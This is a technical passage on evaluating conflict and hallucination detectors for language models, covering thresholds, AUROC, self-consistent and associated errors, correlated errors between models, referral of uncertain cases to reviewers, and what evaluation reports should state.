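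When labels are unclear, changing the threshold can improve the benchmark results without improving the detector. For example, if a benchmark labels rounded figures as conflicts, a lower threshold may match those labels better but also send reviewers more cases of harmless rounding.

Khatri and colleagues' results include errors that a different threshold could fix. They took 96 queries whose sources agreed, rewrote one source of each to give a false answer, and ran the decision models on both versions. A model flagged a query only if "misinformation" was the most probable of the five types. GPT-6 Luna Decisions flagged 23 of the altered versions and one of the originals, while Jev 1.13 flagged 64 altered versions and 17 originals. Yet the probability of "misinformation" separated altered versions from originals equally well for both models, with an AUROC of 0.81. Much of the difference in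 recall therefore comes from where the decision rule divided each model's probabilities. A lower threshold on that probability would recover many of GPT-6 Luna's misses but would also cause more false alarms.

### Detectors that give only a yes or no

Measuring how far an error falls from the threshold requires scores, and many studies have none. Khatri and colleagues released all their models' outputs, including the probabilities. CLAIRE also produces graded scores, although it rarely does so with o3-mini. Cheng and colleagues published results at five thresholds for their rating experiment, but the language models in their main comparison answered only yes or no, as did those tested by Gokul and colleagues.

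ConflictScore also gives a yes or no for each claim. A related number, the share of relevant documents that contradict the claim, measures how evenly the evidence is divided rather than how confident the detector is. The detector may be quite sure that a conflict exists even if only one document in ten contradicts the claim.

A detector's confidence score may not show which of its verdicts are uncertain. Zahweh and colleagues' judge outputs a confidence with each verdict, and the system accepts a conflict if that confidence is above 0.40. On FEVER and SICK, every conflict verdict had a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so no threshold below 0.85 would have changed a decision. Every false alarm therefore had a confidence far above the threshold, even on pairs with too little information to decide.

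Without usable scores, an evaluator can look for unstable decisions by running the detector again or changing something that shouldn't matter. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, the decision models changed their answer on 5% to 42% of queries. Some of that was ordinary variation, since repeating the identical input changed up to 9% of answers. Accuracy changed significantly in only 2 of 22 tests, so the changes corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. An unstable decision is therefore a reason to refer the case to a reviewer, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

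For ConflictScore, the evaluator can count how many document marks would have to change to reverse the decision. If five documents support a claim and one contradicts it, changing that one mark removes the conflict, whereas if three contradict it, all three marks would have to change.

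## Wrong answers that no threshold will catch

Changing the threshold can correct some errors on answers that score close to it, but it can't flag a wrong answer that scores as low as most right ones without flagging many right ones too. Conflict detectors often give wrong answers low scores, because an answer can be wrong without conflicting with anything the detector examines.

### A perfect conflict detector that misses 40% of errors

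Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Sixty of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones involve a conflict. A detector gives those 150 answers a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, so its AUROC against the conflict labels is 1.0.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict (flagged) | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No conflict (not flagged) | 40 | 810 | 850 |

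The same flags score much worse when the labels mark wrong answers instead. Recall is 60%, because the detector finds 60 of the 100 errors. Precision is 60/150, or 40%. The false positive rate is 90/900, or 10%, so AUROC is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75.

The other 40 errors have the same score as 810 right answers, so a threshold low enough to flag them would flag every answer. Better conflict detection can't help either, since the detector already identifies conflicts without error.

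A graded score might help, but the conflict labels can't show whether it does. Pairing each of the 100 wrong answers with each of the 900 right ones gives 90,000 pairs. If the detector scores every conflict above every non-conflict, it ranks 48,600 of these pairs correctly (60 × 810) and 3,600 incorrectly (40 × 90). The other 37,800 depend on how it orders the answers within each row of the table. AUROC for errors could therefore be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96, while AUROC for conflicts stays at 1.0.

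### The same mistake in every sample

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among repeated answers, so it is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on SQuAD. These hallucinations get the lowest possible score, so only a threshold that flags every answer would catch them.

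Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They measured how well four kinds of detector separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The ranges below cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

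| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly, because the team defined these errors by agreement between repeated samples, which is what semantic entropy measures. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5. If every wrong answer scores 0 and a quarter of the right answers vary enough to score higher, AUROC is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. The drop for the other three detectors is more informative, since they don't use repeated samples.

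Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it makes the same mistake 98% of the time, 10 samples all agree in 82% of cases and 50 samples in 36%. But a larger sample also turns up more stray variation when the model's usual answer is right, so it may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

Rewording the question doesn't always expose the error either. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, shuffled the options in a medical question about a pregnant patient. Llama-3-8B changed its answer with the order, but the version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. The team also tested four uncertainty-based detectors on three sets of questions. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between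 right and wrong answers in only six. (These tests compared averages across 16 models, so they don't measure how well a detector sorts individual answers.)

On hard questions, a model can often repeat the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results.

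Larger models may not solve the problem. Within the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. A detector based on repeated sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the model improved.

### Sources that agree on a falsehood

A detector that compares documents has the same weakness. If every page returned by a search gives the same wrong year for a university's founding, the pages don't conflict. If the model learned that year too, its memory doesn't conflict with them either.

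Developers often use a second language model as the other source, and treat agreement between the two as a sign that an answer is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this fails. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

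p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same 0.5% of those claims, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the correlation is 0.25, about the average the team measured for models' written verdicts, both accept the same 2.1%, and disagreement exposes only 57% of the better model's errors.

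The team tested 15 open models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so this error can be found without labels. But if two models both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", each is consistent and they agree, so no contradiction check can find the mistake. On three of the datasets, when two models accepted the same claim in a pair, the claim was false in 8% to 37% of cases. Self-contradictions accounted for only 2 to 11 percentage points of that. Every pair contained a false claim, so the risk would be lower for answers that are mostly right.

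Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted.

Estimates of how often models share mistakes depend on which answers are counted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. The 87% covers only models that had already answered wrongly, choosing among a few options. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently.

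A second model can therefore still add information. When Tan and colleagues combined their probe with one that read a second model's internal activity, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Moving the threshold can't produce this gain because it doesn't change how the detector ranks answers.

### Contradicting evidence that was never retrieved

A detector can't compare an answer with a page that the search didn't return. Under the fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), the claim that a company was founded in 1850 is "refuted" if the evidence gives the year as 1920, but the verdict must be "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention the founding. The rule is sensible, because otherwise every gap in the evidence would count as a conflict, but it lets a false claim pass without a conflict when the page that refutes it is missing.

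Missing evidence limits recall at any threshold. Suppose the search finds the contradicting passage for 60% of false claims, and the detector recognises 90% of the contradictions it is given. Overall recall is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Lowering the threshold can raise the 90% to 100%, but overall recall cannot exceed 60% unless the detector also flags claims for which it has no contradicting evidence.

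Tests that supply the relevant documents measure only the second factor. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) shows how large the difference can be on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. When the search covered a small store of evidence selected using the annotations, the fact-checking model received all the reference evidence for 99 claims. When the search covered the full store, the model received all the cited pages for only six of 100 claims. The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the second count required the exact pages the annotators had cited, and other pages may contain the same facts.

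### Hallucinations built on learned associations

Probes read a model's internal activity, which might let them recognise an error that the model repeats confidently. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by separating two kinds of wrong answer.

Their example of the first kind, which they call an associated hallucination, is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model can use the same association to answer correctly that he studied there and incorrectly that he was born there. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned no such link. For example, when asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, it may answer "Portland" without having learned anything that connects her to the city.

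The team turned Wikidata facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed each sentence. A program compared each answer with the reference, and another language model judged the answers the program didn't match.

To sort the wrong answers, the team blocked attention from the person's name, which stops the model from carrying information about that person forward to the point where it writes the answer. They measured how far this changed the probabilities of the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

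JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing. If blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.5 and one other token has the remaining probability in both cases, the divergence is about 0.10.

The team set the cut-off at the average divergence for right answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated, and those below it as unassociated. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many right answers must also fall below it.

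| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations resembled right answers inside the model. By layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity of last-token activity had fallen to about 0.2 within each of these groups. Among unassociated hallucinations, which formed a separate cluster, it had fallen only to about 0.5. Some resemblance was inevitable because the team had used attention to define the groups, but changing the internal activity directly, at the name or at the last token, also affected right answers and associated hallucinations in similar ways.

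The team then tested three types of probe and three simpler scores. For each kind of hallucination, they trained the probes on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. The agreement score used five samples per question and 200 questions from each group. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
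| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

(For two of the Mistral rows, the paper's main table and its appendix disagree. The main table seems to give the popularity results to the probe on the name, so the figures here come from the appendix.)

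Every detector did much worse on associated hallucinations, and for Llama, the answer's probability and the person's popularity were no better than chance. Changing the threshold doesn't close the gap. The paper reports sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) for Llama's last-token probe at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, associated | Specificity, associated | Sensitivity, unassociated | Specificity, unassociated |
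| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.644 | 0.633 | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 0.601 | 0.679 | 0.867 | 0.925 |
| 0.7 | 0.534 | 0.725 | 0.867 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 0.433 | 0.771 | 0.838 | 0.963 |

Among 200 associated hallucinations and 200 right answers, a threshold of 0.1 catches about 139 errors and produces 83 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.9 avoids 38 of those false alarms but misses 53 more errors. For unassociated hallucinations, the same increase avoids 26 false alarms and misses about 12 more errors, and both rates stay above 0.83.

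Training the model to refuse had similar limits. After fine-tuning on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). After fine-tuning on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

These results come from two small models completing short statements about people, and the team didn't test detectors that ask a model how confident it is. Tan and colleagues had more success with their probes on self-consistent errors, so a model's internal activity can sometimes help identify confident mistakes.

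### How an average hides the failing group

Most evaluations put all wrong answers in one group. If two kinds of error are compared with the same right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. Associated hallucinations were 16% of Llama's wrong answers, so for the probability of the answer:

overall AUROC = 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80

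A detector can have an AUROC of 0.80, which suggests it is fairly useful, even if its scores carry no information about one error in six.

The average also depends on which questions people ask. Cheang and colleagues grouped Llama's answers by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. If the separate AUROCs stayed the same, the overall AUROC for the most popular group would be 0.75. A test dominated by obscure people would therefore overstate how well the detector protects users who mostly ask about famous ones.

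Training a detector on both kinds of error can also weaken it. When the team trained probes on a mixture, AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

An evaluator can find which kinds of error a detector misses by calculating AUROC and recall at the chosen threshold separately for each kind, using the same right answers for every AUROC. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, but separating self-consistent errors, which the model repeats, from errors that vary only requires sampling the model repeatedly.

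### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chat interfaces often hide this text. A detector or user who reads only the answer can miss a conflict described in the reasoning.

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took multiple-choice questions that five models had each answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and added a document supporting a wrong answer. The models then chose an option and justified it in two to four sentences. An LLM judge checked the justification and the reasoning separately for a clear statement that the document contradicted what the model had learned.

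Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned them substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude Sonnet 5 did the reverse.

The difference between the reasoning and justification rates gives only the minimum share of conflicts that appear in the reasoning alone. If a model mentions the conflict in 50% of its reasoning texts and 30% of its justifications, at least 20% of conflicts appear only in the reasoning. The share could be as high as 50% if no response mentions the conflict in both. The exact share is the percentage of responses that mention the conflict in at least one of the two, minus the percentage that mention it in the justification.

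In a second experiment, the models had to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to spot.

### Whether detecting conflicts is useful anyway

Supporters of conflict detection can reply that a flag is useful even when the answer is right. Someone who asks for a town's population is better served by two dated figures than by one, even a correct one. Flags can also direct reviewers to errors. In the 1,000-answer example, a reviewer who checks the 150 flagged answers finds 60 errors, compared with about 15 in a random sample of the same size.

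Conflict labels are the right test when users want to find the conflicts themselves. Wikipedia editors, for instance, want to find contradictory articles, and they found such articles faster with CLAIRE. For these users, a detector has not failed if it misses an error that contradicts nothing.

Conflict detection helps find wrong answers only if conflicts are more common among wrong answers than among right ones. Suppose that 15% of both groups involved a conflict. The detector would still flag 150 answers and have an AUROC of 1.0 on conflict labels, but only 15 of the flagged answers would be wrong, the same number expected in a random sample of 150. An evaluator also needs error labels to tell these two situations apart.

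A flag can even indicate that the answer is right. In the multiple-choice experiment by Luo and colleagues, every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when its justification mentioned the conflict. A detector that looked for such mentions would tend to flag right answers and miss wrong ones. An implausible document is easier both to notice and to reject, so mentioning the conflict may not be what protects the answer.

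An unflagged answer can still be wrong. In the original example, 40 of the 850 unflagged answers (4.7%) are wrong. That is less than half the overall error rate of 10%, but a user who takes "no conflict found" to mean "correct" will accept all 40.

Conflicts may also be too rare in practice to reveal many errors. Augenstein reports that they are uncommon in documents retrieved by real searches, and that artificial test collections exaggerate their effect. If conflicts in the 1,000-answer example were a fifth as common, 12 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones would have them. A perfect conflict detector would still have 40% precision, but would find only 12 of the 100 errors.

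## Referring uncertain cases to a reviewer and reporting the result

A missed conflict and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. An unnoticed contradiction in a hospital protocol could hurt a patient, while a false alarm may take only a few minutes to check. A team that can roughly estimate both harms can use those estimates to calculate its threshold and decide which cases to send to a reviewer.

### The cheapest threshold

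Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose the scores are calibrated, so that a score s is the probability of a conflict. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − s, so its expected cost is (1 − s) × C_FP. Passing it is a mistake with probability s and has an expected cost of s × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − s) × C_FP is less than s × C_FN, and solving for s gives:

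threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Ten cases with that score contain one conflict on average. Flagging all ten causes nine false alarms and passing them all causes one miss, so the two choices are equally bad. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss and the threshold is 0.8. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is the usual 0.5.

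Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule and warns of a common mistake in setting the costs. A German loan dataset assigned a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one. But a bank that rejects an application has the same money afterwards whoever applied, so the two costs should be equal. Likewise, if a person reads every answer a detector flags, the reading costs the same whether or not there is a conflict. Suppose reading costs $10 and an unnoticed conflict costs $100. Then C_FP is $10, but C_FN is $90, because catching the conflict would also have cost $10.

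The base rate is missing from the formula because the scores already reflect it. Scores calibrated on a test set where half the cases are conflicts will be far too high if conflicts make up only 3% of cases in use. Elkan's correction is simplest in terms of odds, s / (1 − s). It multiplies the odds by the new ratio of conflicts to non-conflicts and divides by the old ratio, which are 3/97 and 1 here. An answer then needs an original score of 0.78 to have a real conflict probability of 0.1. A team that applied the 0.1 threshold to the original scores would flag answers with as little as a 0.3% chance of a conflict. The correction assumes that conflicts and non-conflicts each look the same in use as they did in the test.

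If the scores aren't calibrated, the evaluator can add up the penalties for all errors at each threshold on validation data and choose the threshold with the lowest total. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this method.

### Sending a middle band to a person

A single threshold forces a decision on every case, even the most doubtful. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) argues for letting the system abstain instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the standard rule, which is to refer a case when referral has a lower expected loss than either automatic decision.

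Suppose a system can withhold an answer, pass it to the user or refer it to a reviewer. Withholding a good answer costs $10, letting a conflict through costs $90, and a review costs $4. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- pass: 90s
- withhold: 10(1 − s)
- refer: 4

Referral is cheaper than passing when s is above 4/90, or 0.044, and cheaper than withholding when s is below 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, so the system should refer every case between these limits. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives both limits for general costs. The cheaper automatic decision is most expensive when s is 0.1, where passing and withholding each have an expected cost of $9, so a review that costs more than $9 is never worthwhile.

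To see the workload, take 10,000 answers with a base rate of 3% and these calibrated scores:

| Score | Answers | Conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.04 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 0.005 | 8,000 | 40 |

The next table compares a single threshold of 0.1 with referral at two prices per review. At $2, the limits widen to 0.022 and 0.8.

| Policy | Withheld | Referred | Good answers withheld | Conflicts let through | Total cost |
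| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 0.1, no referral | 500 | 0 | 300 | 100 | $12,000 |
| Referral at $4 | 100 | 400 | 10 | 100 | $10,700 |
| Referral at $2 | 100 | 1,900 | 10 | 40 | $7,500 |

At $4, reviewers read only answers that the single threshold would have withheld, so they recover 290 good answers but find no conflicts that it would have let through. At $2, they also read the 1,500 answers scored 0.04 and find 60 more conflicts. WikiCollide's annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. At that speed, the 400 reviews at $4 would take about 43 hours, and the 1,900 at $2 would take about 206.

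Neither policy catches the 40 conflicts in the lowest group, which the detector confidently gets wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes. The two experts in the study by Gokul and colleagues marked only 84 of 100 contradictions, and at that rate reviewers would overlook about 18 of the 110 conflicts in the $4 band. About 118 conflicts would then go undetected.

### Error against the share of answers kept

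A team that can't put a price on errors can plot how the error rate falls as it removes the highest-scoring answers. Researchers call the share of answers kept the coverage, and the error rate among them the selective risk. If every conflict in the example counts as an error, the curve passes through these points:

| Answers kept | Errors among them | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 300 | 3.0% |
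| 99% | 210 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 160 | 1.6% |
| 95% | 100 | 1.1% |
| 80% | 40 | 0.5% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point. A team can fix the highest acceptable error rate and keep as many answers as possible, or fix the share it must keep and minimise the error rate. With these groups, a limit of 2% means keeping 98% of answers. A team that can review only 5% of answers ends up with an error rate of 1.1%. An error rate measured on a sample may not hold on new cases, so Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method that keeps a classifier within a chosen error rate with high probability. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while keeping almost 60% of the images. (An answer counted as correct if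 the right label was among the classifier's top five.)

Unlike AUROC, the curve depends on how often the language model is wrong. In the example, the AUROC is 0.90. If a weaker model were wrong 30% of the time and the detector ranked its errors just as well, the AUROC would still be 0.90. But after removing 5% of that model's answers, even a perfect detector would leave errors in 25 of every 95 remaining answers. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC because it compares the detectors alone. Someone deciding whether to release the whole system needs the curve.

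The area under the curve is a common summary, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a few high-confidence errors can dominate it. Suppose one of 20 answers is wrong and the detector ranks it as the most reliable. The error rate is then 100% when the system keeps one answer, 50% when it keeps two, and so on, and the area is 0.18. Moving the error from first place to second lowers the area by 0.05, while moving it from tenth place to last lowers it by only 0.036. In one comparison on real data, the highest-confidence errors were largely ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the area partly measured label noise.

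Traub and colleagues instead count the answers that are both kept and wrong as a share of all answers. Averaged over every possible cut-off, with a for the share of answers that are correct, this is:

average undetected error = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 leaves an average of about 34 errors undetected per 10,000 answers when the model is wrong 3% of the time, and 660 when it is wrong 30% of the time. Rescoring 13 confidence measures this way changed the top three on five of six datasets.

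### A stronger model as the reviewer

The reviewer can also be a more expensive model. The *ConflictRAG* detector, for example, sends its uncertain document pairs to a language model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 4,850 judgements about which response was better or whether evidence supported an answer. The decision model Jev judged each case first. Its verdict stood if its highest probability was at least 0.9, and GPT-6 decided the other 23% of cases. On those, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. The combined system was right on 90.2% of all cases, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, and cost a third as much.

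The team also tested how to choose the threshold from about 100 labelled cases. For each case they subtracted the stronger model's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the combination's. A simple rule accepts the cheapest threshold whose average loss is at most two percentage points. A stricter rule applies that limit to a pessimistic estimate:

average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

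On one set, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simple rule. The pessimistic estimate of its loss was 4.3 points, so the stricter rule chose 0.95, which lost none. The stricter rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

Referral fails when confidence doesn't indicate which decisions are wrong. On free-form answers with no reference text, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498 for detecting its own errors, so no threshold would have helped. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a judge that was so rarely confident that a threshold meant to preserve accuracy sent 92% to 100% of cases to a stronger model. Sending the same number of randomly chosen cases worked about as well.

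Referring uncertain cases to a second model also fails to improve accuracy if both models make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked the verdicts of three LLM judges on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The LLMs gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Combinations that started with Jev and used these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. Some of Jev's apparent errors may be due to doubtful labels, since human raters disagreed on most of those that had several ratings.

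### Decision models that classify conflicts

In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues tried the same kind of referral with decision models that identify why sources disagree. The reason matters because a system should present both sides of a contested question but ignore a source that is wrong. Each query in their benchmark, CONFLICTS, comes with about nine Google results. The team used 52 queries to choose settings and tested on the other 406. Of those 406, 143 had no conflict, 102 had complementary answers, 102 had conflicting opinions, 55 had outdated information and 4 had misinformation.

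The 11 decision models, from seven providers, chose the right type for 50.0% to 67.0% of queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model, was right on 70.0%. The decision models' confidence ranked their own errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.76. The team then sent each model's least confident quarter of queries to Gemini and compared the result with sending a random quarter. Four of the models show the range:

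| Model | Accuracy alone | AUROC of confidence | Least confident quarter sent | Random quarter sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0% | 0.73 | 70.9% | 67.7% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 58.1% | 0.76 | 66.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3% | 0.65 | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0% | 0.64 | 56.4% | 55.0% |

Referring each model's least confident quarter of answers to Gemini beat random referral for ten of the 11 models, by up to 4.9 points, or about 20 queries. Khatri and colleagues attribute the one exception, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, to its weak AUROC, but Classify-1 had a slightly lower AUROC and still gained 1.4 points. AUROC measures the ranking of all answers, whereas the gain depends on how many errors are in the least confident quarter and whether Gemini corrects them.

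For eight of the 11 models, the combination's accuracy was not significantly different from Gemini's, at 25% to 37% of the cost. With only 406 queries, however, the comparison could have missed a real loss of a few percentage points. About three in ten queries still got the wrong type.

The models changed their choice for up to 9.4% of queries on identical reruns, and for 5.4% to 42.1% when the team reordered the search results. A model that answers repeated requests consistently can still be sensitive to the order of the results, so repeating a request is not enough to test stability. GPT-6 Luna was one of five models that gave identical answers to repeated requests, yet its accuracy fell by 4.7 and 5.7 points in two reorderings, far more than the 0.7 points it gained from referral.

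### What a report should state

Readers can judge a detector's results only if the report contains the following.

- How the team made the labels and how often a check found them wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues had people recheck 240 disputed or sampled answers from HaluEval. Jev's errors on them fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4, which reversed the order of the two models.
- The base rate in each collection, because precision and F1 depend on it.
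- Results for simple baselines on the same cases, such as flagging everything or ranking by answer length. A system that refers cases also needs a comparison with random referral of the same number, since any referral to a better reviewer raises accuracy.
- Which data the team used to choose the threshold, and how it split them from the test data. A threshold chosen on the test set makes F1 too high. If the choice reflects costs, the report should give those too.
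- All four counts at that threshold. Readers can use them to calculate any other rate or apply their own costs. The two safety judges that Collot and colleagues compared differ by 16 misses and 64 false alarms, so the one with fewer misses is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. If the system refers cases, readers also need the number referred and the errors among the rest.
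- A confidence interval for each main result, with the number of conflicts. Cherif reports an AUROC of 0.932 from 200 answers, only five of them wrong, with a bootstrap interval of 0.88 to 0.98. A bootstrap reuses the same five errors and can't show what a sixth might score. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.08, so the true value could be below 0.80.
- Results for each type of conflict, with the number of cases. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, F1 for outdated information ranged from 0.28 to 0.73 across the decision models, and no model exceeded 0.12 for misinformation. With four misinformation cases in the test, the second result says little about how well the models would recognise it elsewhere. If the report also gives an overall figure, it should explain how the team combined the groups. Cherif's best detector was self-evaluation when all answers were pooled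 and self-consistency when each combination of model and subject counted equally.
- A random sample of the errors, with the text, label and score of each, and some correct decisions for comparison. Readers can then see whether the detector or the label was wrong. In the audit of ConflictScore, 28 of 50 apparent errors came from wrong or outdated labels, which no summary score would have revealed.
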